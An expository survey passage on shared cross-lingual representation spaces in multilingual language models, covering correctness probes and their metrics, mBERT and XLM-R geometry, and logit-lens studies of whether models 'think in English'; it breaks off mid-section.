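# Shared representation spaces in multilingual language models and the correctness signals they carry

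## What is a correctness signal, and what would make it language-agnostic?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in many languages. The network turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and in the middle of the network the lists for an English sentence and its Japanese translation are often close together. Researchers call the region where this happens a shared, or language-agnostic, representation space. Separate research, almost all of it in English, found that the same internal numbers carry a correctness signal, or information that predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether this signal lies in the shared space. If it does, a detector of wrong answers built from French examples should also work in Polish or Japanese. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested this directly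 on six languages.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025, *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*).

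A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

hₗ(t) = hₗ₋₁(t) + gₗ( hₗ₋₁(1), …, hₗ₋₁(t) )

Here hₗ(t) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, and gₗ is that layer's computation, which takes the vectors of token t and every earlier token as input. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because gₗ uses all the earlier tokens, the hidden state of a prompt's last token can contain information about the entire question. Most correctness studies therefore use the hidden state of either the last query token, just before the model starts to answer, or the last answer token, when the answer is complete.

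A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns a score. The linear kind is

score = σ(v·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The vector v has as many entries as h. The product v·h measures how far h lies along the direction v, b shifts the result up or down, and the sigmoid σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. To build a correctness probe, researchers ask a model thousands of questions, store a hidden state for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and choose v and b so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. For Llama 3.1 8B, this means fitting 4,097 numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged.

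### Four things a probe can detect

What a probe detects depends on its labels, since nothing in the formula is specific to correctness. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) fits the formula to multiple-choice options labeled correct or incorrect. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) fits the same sigmoid to the label "hard problem", using the activations of selected neurons.

The literature on "what models know" mixes four such labels. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Sydney".

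- Correctness of the model's own answer. The label here is "wrong", and it belongs to this model and this answer. Another model that answers "Canberra" gets the opposite label on the same question.
- Truth of a given statement. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true whichever model reads it, and whatever that model would have answered.
- Answerability. The question about Australia has an answer. "What is the capital of Antarctica?" has none.
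- Difficulty. This is how often people, or models, get the question right.

Experiments on truth use different kinds of data from experiments on correctness. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) exclude question answering from their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under it. They also chose statements that their models very probably understand, and paired each city with both a right and a wrong country. This makes the false statements about as hard as the true ones. A correctness dataset cannot have this balance, because it needs questions that the model fails, and models fail more often on hard questions. Its labels are therefore correlated with difficulty, which is the main confound in this field.

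Difficulty also depends on who is answering. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) probes 60 model variants for human success rates on one set of mathematics problems and for language models' success rates on another. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares difficulty for humans with difficulty for the model, using the same hidden states from before the model answers. Linear probes recover both, but they recover the human ratings more easily. In GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning levels, the difficulty that the probe predicts for the model correlates less with the human ratings at higher levels, and the probe also becomes worse at predicting the model's success.

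### Measuring a probe

Suppose a probe gives five answers the confidences .9, .7, .6, .4 and .2, and only the first and third answers are correct.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Suppose two correct answers score .9 and .6, and three wrong answers score .7, .4 and .2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except .6 against .7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about .83. Random scores would give .5 and a perfect ranking 1.

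Calibration is how closely the confidences match the actual share of correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and share correct in each bin, weighted by bin size. With one bin above .5 and one below, the three answers in the upper bin have an average confidence of .73 and two are correct, a gap of .07. The two answers in the lower bin have an average confidence of .3 and neither is correct, a gap of .3. The ECE is 3/5 × .07 + 2/5 × .3, or .16. This value depends on the choice of bins, and would be .36 if each answer had its own bin.

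The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

( .1² + .7² + .4² + .4² + .2² ) / 5 = .86 / 5 = .172

The Brier score, for which lower is better, depends on both ranking and calibration, while AUROC ignores calibration. If we square every confidence in the example, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the Brier score falls to .143 and the ECE to about .05. A probe that gives every answer a confidence of .4, the share of correct answers, has an ECE of 0 even though its AUROC is .5, which is no better than chance. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

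### Correctness probing in English

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. In some experiments the model proposed an answer and then gave a probability, P(True), that the answer was right. In others it predicted P(IK), for "I know", from the question alone. To train P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, used the share of correct ones as the target, and added an output to the model that gave the score at the last token. They fine-tuned the whole model along with this output, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe, because the training may have created part of the signal that P(IK) measures.

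A P(IK) classifier trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of .864 on new trivia questions, .928 on arithmetic, .687 on writing Python functions and .606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Its Brier score on arithmetic was .194, against .042 for a version that also had arithmetic in its training tasks, so its ranking of questions transferred to arithmetic far better than its probabilities did. P(IK) also changed with context. For a question about an obscure rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

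Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small non-linear network on a model's hidden states without changing the model. They used 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested the classifier on a topic it had not seen in training. At the best layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, accuracy fell to 64% at best, and it recovered to 71% only after they used some of those sentences to adjust the cut-off between "true" and "false". All the experiments were in English. They expected a classifier trained in one language to work on statements in another, but left the test to future work.

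Critics soon pointed out that such probes failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that they had detected something merely correlated with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark tested this in the LLaMA-2 family. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe for one would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared a direction. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly labelled more than 95% of English statements about the meaning of Spanish words in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark concluded that a general truth direction emerges with scale, but conceded that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

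### Predicting success before the answer

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tests, in English, whether a model's hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model has produced anything, predicts whether its answer will be correct. The experiment covers six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses a simple probe whose direction is the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model got right and the average for questions it got wrong. A question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction.

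They learned the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier whose only input was an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
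|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | .73–.83 | .76–.85 | .50–.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | .68–.83 | .58–.72 | .50–.64 |
| Country of a city | .73–.88 | .66–.71 | .50–.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | .78–.86 | .34–.53 | .50–.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | .59–.77 | .57–.64 | .50–.67 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | .50–.60 | .56–.60 | .50–.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier outperforms the probe for five of the six models, so much of what the probe predicts there is evidently available from the question alone, without access to the model. The probe does better when the topic changes, though not in every case. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat the probe on simple arithmetic, .91 to .84, and the text classifier did better than the probe on the medals questions for Qwen 2.5 7B. No method works well on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that factual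 recall and arithmetic reasoning rely on different internal mechanisms. But the probe does well on simple arithmetic, so the difficulty seems to be with multi-step problems, where much of what determines whether the answer is correct happens after the question ends.

A probe trained to find the direction performed robustly with as few as 160 examples, and 2,560 matched the full training set of more than 48,000. The signal is weak in early layers and levels off around the middle of the network. When a model replied "I don't know", the question usually fell at the far negative end of the direction, beyond those it answered incorrectly, so the direction may track something like confidence. However, the directions learned separately from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so within a single language, a probe can do well on its own dataset using a direction that is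 of little use elsewhere.

### Three claims about a shared signal

To say that a model has a language-agnostic correctness signal can mean three things of rising strength.

The weakest claim is that correctness is readable in each language separately. To support it, researchers train a probe on labelled examples in each language and test it on new questions in that language. The AUROC should be well above .5, and preferably above what a classifier gets from the question text. Good results in six languages wouldn't show that the languages share a signal, because each could have its own unrelated direction, as the smaller English datasets did.

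A stronger claim is that one direction separates correct from incorrect answers in many languages. Zero-shot transfer tests this by fitting v and b on a source language, then using them unchanged to score answers in a target language that contributed no labelled examples. The natural comparison is with an oracle probe, which is trained on the target language itself. Datasets with the same questions in every language make this comparison fair, provided that no test question is a translation of a training question. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognising the question.

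Here the difference between discrimination and calibration starts to matter. Suppose that Japanese hidden states were simply French ones plus a constant vector m, the difference between the average hidden states (the language means) of the two languages. The probe would then compute

v·(h + m) + b = (v·h + b) + v·m

The score of every Japanese answer shifts by the same amount, v·m, before the sigmoid. The ranking among Japanese answers, and therefore their AUROC, stays the same, but all the confidences come out too high or too low. A probe can therefore be poorly calibrated in a new language even when the languages share a correctness direction. An AUROC near .5 in a language where the oracle probe does well is evidence against a shared direction. Even if the probe transfers successfully, the direction could encode question difficulty rather than correctness, since questions that are easy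 in French tend to be easy in Japanese.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction. A probe can pick up information that has no effect on the model's behaviour, so evidence of use has to come from changing the hidden state along v while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Marks and Tegmark did this for truth. They asked LLaMA-2 models to label statements TRUE or FALSE, and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements. Their measure is 0 if the verdict does not change and 1 if the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

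In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities and tested on the Spanish vocabulary statements, the difference of averages scored .77. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way of fitting the sigmoid formula, scored only .13, although both probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that if another feature overlaps with truth in the hidden states, logistic regression tilts its direction away from that feature to separate the training data, and so misses the direction along which the model stores truth. A direction trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text scored .70, despite being a poor classifier of truth. Classification accuracy is therefore a bad guide to how much a direction affects the model's output.

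*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports similar tests of confidence. Steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states during a run, changed how often models declined to answer. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes that could produce it, attributed 67% of the change to shifted confidence and 26% to a change in the model's policy for declining. The paper also found that the confidence a model states in words separates right from wrong answers less well than its calibrated confidence does, but still helps predict when the model declines.

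*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) examined six diffusion models for code, which produce a program by gradually removing noise from a draft. Linear probes found correctness-related information in all six, but steering gave no dependable gain. The models may still use this information. It could lead a model to hold back when an answer is likely to be wrong, without helping it find the right one. An experiment testing whether a model uses the signal therefore has to state beforehand which behaviour should change.

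For a multilingual model, the intervention must also work across languages. Researchers would take a direction learned from French answers, add it while the model works in Japanese, and check that the model's willingness to answer changes about as much as it does with a direction learned from Japanese.

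## How was a shared space across languages first measured?

The geometric evidence for a shared space comes from encoders, an older kind of language model. An encoder fills in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap, and does not write answers. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), an encoder from Google, learned to do this on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, without any translations linking the languages. It has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. Researchers worked out the geometry of such models between 2019 and 2022, and many of the methods now used on larger models date from that period.

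### Subtracting each language's mean

If mBERT's hidden-state space is shared across languages, the difference between a sentence's vector and its translation's should depend only on the two languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested this with 5,000 translated sentence pairs. The researchers averaged each sentence's token vectors into one vector, then computed the average difference between, for example, the English vectors and their German counterparts. They added this difference to each English vector and counted how often the nearest German vector belonged to the right translation.

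Finding this step requires only the mean of each language, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019) estimated these means from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per language. They subtracted each language's mean from that language's hidden states, which is called centring, and compared the results on several tasks.

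A linear classifier identified the correct language for 91.9% of the original sentence vectors, but only 28.5% of the centred ones. Guessing among 104 languages would be right about 1% of the time, so centring removes a lot of the information about language, but far from all of it.

Centring also made translations easier to find. Among 3,000 sentences in six languages, the nearest vector belonged to the right translation for 77.6% of sentences before centring and 83.8% after. Libovický and colleagues also fitted a linear map into the English space on a small set of translated sentences, and with it the figure was 98.3%. The languages therefore differ by more than a constant shift, but a linear map corrects most of the remaining difference.

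Results were much worse for translation-quality estimation, where the task is to predict how many edits a human translator would need to correct a machine translation, here from English to German. If distance in the space measured lost meaning, bad translations should lie further from their source sentences. With centred vectors the correlation was .005, effectively zero, although the paper calls it mild. The linear map raised it to .163. A regression trained on both sentences reached .419, but one given only the English source still reached .362. Most of what could be predicted about a translation's quality could therefore be predicted from the source sentence alone, presumably because complex sentences are harder to translate. Difficulty confounds correctness probes in the same way.

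Libovický and colleagues also trained mBERT further to stop a classifier from identifying the language. Identification fell to 23.0% even without centring, but retrieval did not improve (75.5%, against the original model's 77.6%). Hidden states can evidently lose information about their language without moving closer to their translations. The researchers concluded overall that mBERT did not represent similar meanings similarly enough for direct use in zero-shot tasks.

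### Language mean, shared part and remainder

We can write the hidden state of sentence i in language L as a sum:

h(i, L) = μ(L) + s(i) + r(i, L)

Here μ(L) is the language mean, and s(i) is the part that translations of the sentence share, calculated by averaging h(i, L) − μ(L) over the languages. The remainder, r(i, L), depends on both the sentence and the language. Centring removes μ(L), but it brings translations together only if r(i, L) is small.

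Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, and we had three sentences in French and Japanese.

| Sentence | French | Japanese | Either one, minus its language mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | (8, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (5, −3) | (−1, −2) |
| Mean | (1, 4) | (6, −1) | (0, 0) |

Before centring, Japanese sentence 2 is the nearest Japanese point to all three French sentences, so retrieval by straight-line distance gets one of three right. After centring, the two clusters coincide, leaving a remainder of zero, and retrieval gets all three right.

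Rotating the Japanese cluster by 90 degrees around its mean moves its centred points to (−1, 2), (−1, −1) and (2, −1). The two languages still have the same mean and occupy the same plane, but every French vector is now at right angles to its translation, and the nearest neighbour is wrong for all three sentences. The remainder is now as large as the shared part. The languages share a space both before and after the rotation, but a linear probe fitted to the French points would transfer to the Japanese ones only before it. Afterwards, the probe would measure an unrelated feature in the Japanese points.

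### What the language mean contains

A language's mean vector seems to encode grammatical properties as well as identify the language. Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *Cross-neutralising*, trained probes to predict 25 grammatical properties of languages, such as whether a genitive comes before or after its noun. When they subtracted a test language's own mean, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The probes had been trained on uncentred vectors, so this drop could simply have come from shifting their inputs. But when they subtracted the Spanish mean from the other languages' vectors in mBERT, accuracy on the genitive property fell by an average of 50 percentage points for languages with the same order as Spanish and hardly changed for the rest. So languages that share a grammatical property seem to encode it in their means in a common way.

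The mean also affects which language the model produces. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, gave mBERT English sentences and added the difference between the French and English means to the hidden states at layer 10. French tokens then made up 42% of the output, not counting tokens that both languages use. The share was 76% when they added twice the difference and 96% when they added three times the difference. Some of the new tokens translated the English ones, but the sentences were not usable translations. The shift only slightly improved how well a classifier trained in English worked in other languages. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) reports that the same arithmetic, subtracting one language's vector and adding another's, can translate single words and works best between related languages such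 as Arabic and Hebrew.

### The geometry of 88 languages in XLM-R

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) made the most thorough study of this period in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*. They ran web text through XLM-R, a 12-layer encoder, in 88 of the 100 languages it was trained on. For nearly every language, they collected about 262,000 hidden states at each layer and computed their mean. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the hidden states varied most, and kept enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance. The median language needed 335 of the 768 dimensions.

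The mean μ_A and the matrix V_A, whose columns are the directions for language A, define a flat region of the space, or affine subspace. A hidden state x can be projected onto it:

Proj_A(x) = μ_A + V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A)

The projection keeps the part of x that lies along A's directions and sets everything else to A's mean. To test whether the model relies on what the projection discards, Chang and colleagues replaced the hidden states at one layer with their projections and let the later layers run as usual. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions of the text get worse.

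Projecting a language's representations onto that language's own subspace did little harm, so the discarded dimensions mattered little. Projecting them onto another language's subspace raised perplexity substantially. But shifting that other subspace to pass through the original language's mean left the harm in the middle layers only moderately greater than with the language's own subspace. Most of the damage there had therefore come from the wrong mean rather than the wrong directions.

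They also compared the subspaces directly. If K_A and K_B are the covariance matrices of two languages, which record how far the hidden states spread in each direction, the distance between them is

d(A, B) = √( Σᵢ log² λᵢ )

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. Each eigenvalue is a ratio of B's variance to A's, so if the two clouds have the same shape, every λᵢ is 1 and the distance is 0. The formula ignores the means. To give the numbers a meaning, Chang and colleagues rotated each language's cloud by known angles and measured its distance from itself. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than 5 degrees. Spanish and Chinese, at layer 8, were about 2 degrees apart.

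Covariance cannot show that the same meanings lie in the same places. If we reflected every Japanese hidden state through the Japanese mean, the covariance would not change, but every feature would point in the opposite direction. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that two languages may have the same distribution along an axis but use it for different features, so they looked for axes with a known meaning. Nouns, verbs and adjectives from all the tested languages formed common clusters along the same axes, though XLM-R's input does not mark parts of speech. As far as one can judge from plots, the languages align for at least this feature.

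Shifting also changed the language of XLM-R's predictions. Chang and colleagues added μ_B − μ_A to the hidden states of language A, and separately projected them onto B's subspace. Each step alone substantially increased the share of predicted tokens that belonged to language B. Together they raised it from 10% to 47%, while the share belonging to language A fell from 75% to 21%. (These shares leave out tokens common to almost all languages, such as numerals and punctuation.) More than half of the predictions were still outside language B's vocabulary, so the means and subspaces capture much, but not all, of what makes a language distinct.

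The authors use the word "shared" in a limited sense. Hidden states in different languages hardly overlap in the full space because their means differ, and their common structure appears only when they are projected onto particular axes. The sample may also make the languages look more alike than they would in a broader one, since 52 of the 88 are Indo-European and only two are African.

### From shared to transferable

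Natural languages share words, names and numerals, so it is hard to tell why their representations align. Two studies of small artificial models avoid this problem.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer models to add numbers modulo 113 in two "languages" that had no tokens in common. The models solved the task almost perfectly in both languages. The hidden states for the answers lay in nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace, with an overlap of .944, compared with .211 for random subspaces. Removing the directions found in one language destroyed accuracy in the other, which shows that the models depended on this subspace. Yet the average cosine similarity between the hidden states for the same answer in the two languages was .015, close to the zero produced by the quarter turn in the French and Japanese example.

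All sums remain true if we multiply every number by a constant k, because ka + kb = k(a + b). Learning addition therefore doesn't require the model to represent 7 similarly in both languages. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained the models to pick the larger of two numbers, only one way of matching the numbers across languages remained possible, and the average similarity rose to .843. Training on subtraction as well as addition determined the match only for zero, through equations of the form a − a = 0.

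They then measured the accuracy of linear probes in zero-shot transfer between the two languages.

| What the model had learned | Detecting a sum of 0 | Detecting a sum of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | .502 | .502 |
| Addition and subtraction | .857 | .505 |
| Addition and picking the larger number | .759 | .735 |

Chance performance is .5. In the models trained on addition and subtraction, a probe for the number zero transfers but a probe for the number one does not, although both use the same hidden states in the same shared subspace. So when a probe for one property works across languages, that is only weak evidence that a probe for another property will, and a correctness signal needs to be tested separately.

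In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) asked whether aligned representations are enough for transfer between languages. They trained models to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Each artificial language had its own tokens for the moves, so many languages could describe the same game. To measure alignment, they trained a small non-linear probe to recover the board from hidden states in one language and tested it on another.

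When two languages had no tokens in common, the probe got 53% of the squares right in the other language. With two shared tokens, this rose to 97%, about as accurate as a probe used in its own language. Some pairs with more complicated vocabularies needed four. Two languages with no tokens in common also aligned if each shared tokens with a third. Hua and colleagues then used the probes to edit the model's internal representation of the board. In aligned models, a probe from the other language changed the predicted moves about as accurately as the language's own probe, so the model used the same board representation in both languages.

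The researchers then trained new models only on games that began with the same three moves, which left room to improve, and fine-tuned them on more varied games in one language. The models got better in that language but, surprisingly, worse in the other, even when the representations were well aligned. Improvement carried over only when the models also predicted moves in both languages using a shared set of output tokens. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning in one language adjusts how the model maps the board representation to that language's tokens, which doesn't help with a language that has different tokens.

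The probe transferred between languages, since that was how Hua and colleagues measured alignment, but improvements in the model's behaviour did not. If the same holds for natural languages, a correctness probe trained on French answers might work on Japanese ones even though training the model on French does not improve its Japanese. However, Othello is far simpler than natural language, and the Othello languages had fewer than 180 tokens each.

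Some probes recovered the board in the other language almost perfectly but with black and white reversed. Hua and colleagues counted these as successes because all the information was there. A correctness probe that similarly reversed correct and incorrect would have an AUROC far below .5.

### What work on decoder models keeps and revises

Today's chat models are decoders, which process text from left to right and write answers. Their representations of different languages are also most alike in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) finds this in LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B by checking whether a sentence's neighbours in English match its translation's neighbours in Italian, Dutch, Japanese or Korean. This measure would give the French and Japanese clusters a perfect score even after the quarter turn, because turning a cluster does not change which points are neighbours.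 A high score is therefore evidence that the languages have similar structure, but not that a probe would transfer between them. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports a related pattern in single neurons. In BLOOM-560M, the neurons most specific to a concept overlap across languages mainly in layers 10 to 17, and they overlap more later in training.

The main revision concerns how to measure similarity. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, showed that the raw cosine similarity between translations is misleading. In some languages, every sentence is similar to every English sentence, translation or not. Across 116 languages, the average similarity of translations to English correlated at more than .9 with the average similarity of unrelated sentences, in both Gemma 1 and Llama 1. Their alternative compares each pair of translations with all the wrong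 pairs:

score = share of sentences i for which c(i, i) > c(i, j) and c(i, i) > c(j, i) for every j ≠ i

Here c(i, j) is the cosine similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in English. With 100 sentences, an unrelated pair would pass about once in 199 tries. Each sentence's vector is an average over its tokens, weighted by position because a decoder's later tokens contain information from more of the sentence than its earlier ones.

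The score's correlation with a model's performance in each language averaged .90 across nine models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. In a direct comparison on a reading test, the correlation was .93 for Gemma 1 and .84 for Llama 1, compared with .77 and .65 for raw cosine similarity. The score is therefore a good predictor, but this does not show that alignment causes the performance, because more training text in a language could improve both. *LinguaMap* (2026) still uses plain cosine similarity on averaged hidden states and describes it as robust.

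*Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) also splits representations into a language-specific and a language-agnostic part, but it replaces the simple mean with LEACE, a transformation after which no linear classifier can separate the languages.

Decoder models differ in how much their middle layers lose the mark of the input language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) measures how clearly a hidden state belongs to the region typical of one language. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, this separation drops sharply near the start but recovers through the middle and late layers, whereas in Apertus-8B it stays low until the late layers. Using their score at each model's best layer, Kargaran and colleagues found an average alignment with English of .25 for Llama 2 7B and .65 for Llama 3.1 8B. Alignment also varies by language.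 Even in Llama 3.1 8B, languages with very little text on the web stayed in separate clusters in the middle layers, where the others had mixed.

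## Is the shared space English or independent of any language?

Most generative models learn mainly from English text, so the space their languages share could be English. The model would then translate a Chinese question into English, work out the answer and translate the answer into Chinese. Alternatively, the middle layers could represent meanings in a form that belongs to no language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, add a third possibility, a separate space for each input language.

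Kyriakou and colleagues reviewed this literature and found no consensus, and part of the disagreement is over what "English" means. They list the best-known experiment, on Llama 2, as evidence for an English space, while Schut and colleagues cite it as evidence for a language-agnostic one.

### What the logit lens finds in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, ran that experiment. Their tool, the logit lens, reuses the last step of text generation. After the final layer, a model compares the hidden state h with a stored vector u(w) for every token w in its vocabulary:

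z(w) = u(w)·h

P(w) = exp z(w) / Σ exp z(w′)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama 2. The larger the product z(w), the more likely w is to come next. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can put one from a middle layer into the same formula. The result is the word the model would produce if its remaining layers were skipped.

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word so they could tell which language each layer's prediction was in. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the Chinese blank. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the probabilities of, for example, 花 and "flower" at each layer. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap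 in a Chinese sentence. English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese 0.13%.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, although the French-to-Chinese prompts contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. This happened in all three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. When the task was just to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

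It would be easy to conclude that Llama 2 translates into English, but Wendler and colleagues did not. They also measured how closely a hidden state lines up with the vocabulary as a whole, which they call its token energy:

E(h)² = mean of cos²(h, u(w)) over all w / mean of cos²(u(w), u(w′)) over all w and w′

A hidden state has an energy of 1, or 100%, if it lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. The 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases when translating into Chinese.

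| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Likelier language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

In the first phase, the lens reveals almost nothing, as its uncertainty is close to the roughly 15 bits that choosing at random among 32,000 tokens would give. In the second, it reveals English words, but most of the hidden state points in directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token. Wendler and colleagues think the model uses these directions for context and other information it needs later. They also think that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English.

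### How the lens can return English words without any translation

A hidden state with nothing English in it can still decode to an English word. Suppose hidden states had three numbers, the first representing language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second the concept of a flower, and the third everything else. Let the output vector for the token "flower" be (−.6, .8, 0) and the one for 花 be (.8, .6, 0). The English token has the larger second number because, as Wendler and colleagues suggest, English words lie closer to the concepts. A hidden state of (0, 1, 0), which contains the concept but no language, has a dot product of .8 with "flower" and .6 with 花, so it decodes to the English word.

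A middle-layer hidden state of (0, 3, 9) has a concept but no language. Its product with "flower" is 2.4 and its product with 花 is 1.8. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 65%. A later layer then adds 2 to the first number, which changes the products to 1.2 and 3.4 and raises the probability of 花 to 90%. The model goes from no language to Chinese without passing through English, yet the lens would show an English phase. The 9 has no effect on either probability, although it is the largest number in the hidden state.

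The logit lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so it assigns a language even to a state that has none. The tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, would not settle whether the shared space is English. It learns to predict the model's final output from each middle layer, so it would turn an English middle state into the Chinese word the model eventually outputs.

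Llama 2's vocabulary also favours English. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were. Wendler and colleagues noticed that the English phase seemed weaker where a language had tokens of its own. The lead of English may therefore partly reflect which words the model has tokens for.

### Models with a different dominant language

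If the shared space were English, a model trained mainly on Chinese should lack it or have a Chinese one. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 with Baichuan-2, whose training text was mostly Chinese, and with BLOOM, whose training text had no dominant language. They gave each model 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, and measured the cosine similarity between hidden states at the last token. In the middle layers of all four models, translations were clearly more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, so by this measure BLOOM has a shared space too.

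They then used the logit lens to estimate which language each layer's hidden states were closest to. The estimate adds up the lens probabilities of all tokens, weighting each token by how typical it is of language L:

P(L | h) ∝ Σ P(L | w) P(w | h)

On 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the middle layers of the Llama models favoured English even when the text was Chinese, while Baichuan-2 favoured Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM did not clearly favour any language, and the tokens nearest to its hidden states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

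Translations lie close together whether or not one language dominates the training text, but the words that the lens finds nearby depend on which language dominates. Llama's English phase therefore results from its training, and the shared space doesn't depend on that phase.

Wu and colleagues also found English words in the middle layers when the input was computer code. At the commas in a Python list such as [1.0, 2.0, 3.0], Llama 2's middle layers were closer to the word "and" than to the next token. When the model was about to fill in a function argument, these layers were closer to the argument's name, such as "end", than to the value that followed. "And" is probably just the nearest word to the idea that another item is coming, since Llama 2 is unlikely to translate Python into English prose to continue a list.

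Changing representations in the shared space using the dominant language also had predictable effects on the model's output for other languages and kinds of data. The model therefore uses this space, which the similarity between representations of translations could not show on its own.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models retrained on different proportions of English and other languages. It breaks each model's computation into features that respond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a language. Shared representations formed even when the training text had no English, or no dominant language. The researchers could also change the output language by altering a small set of language features in the final layers, where Wendler and colleagues saw Chinese replace English.

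### English in longer texts

Schut and colleagues make the strongest case that the shared space is English. They had four open models (Gemma 2 27B, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 35B) write 720 sentences each. For every word a model produced, they used the logit lens to check whether the word's English equivalent had appeared in earlier layers. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as English words, but "du" and "le" did not.

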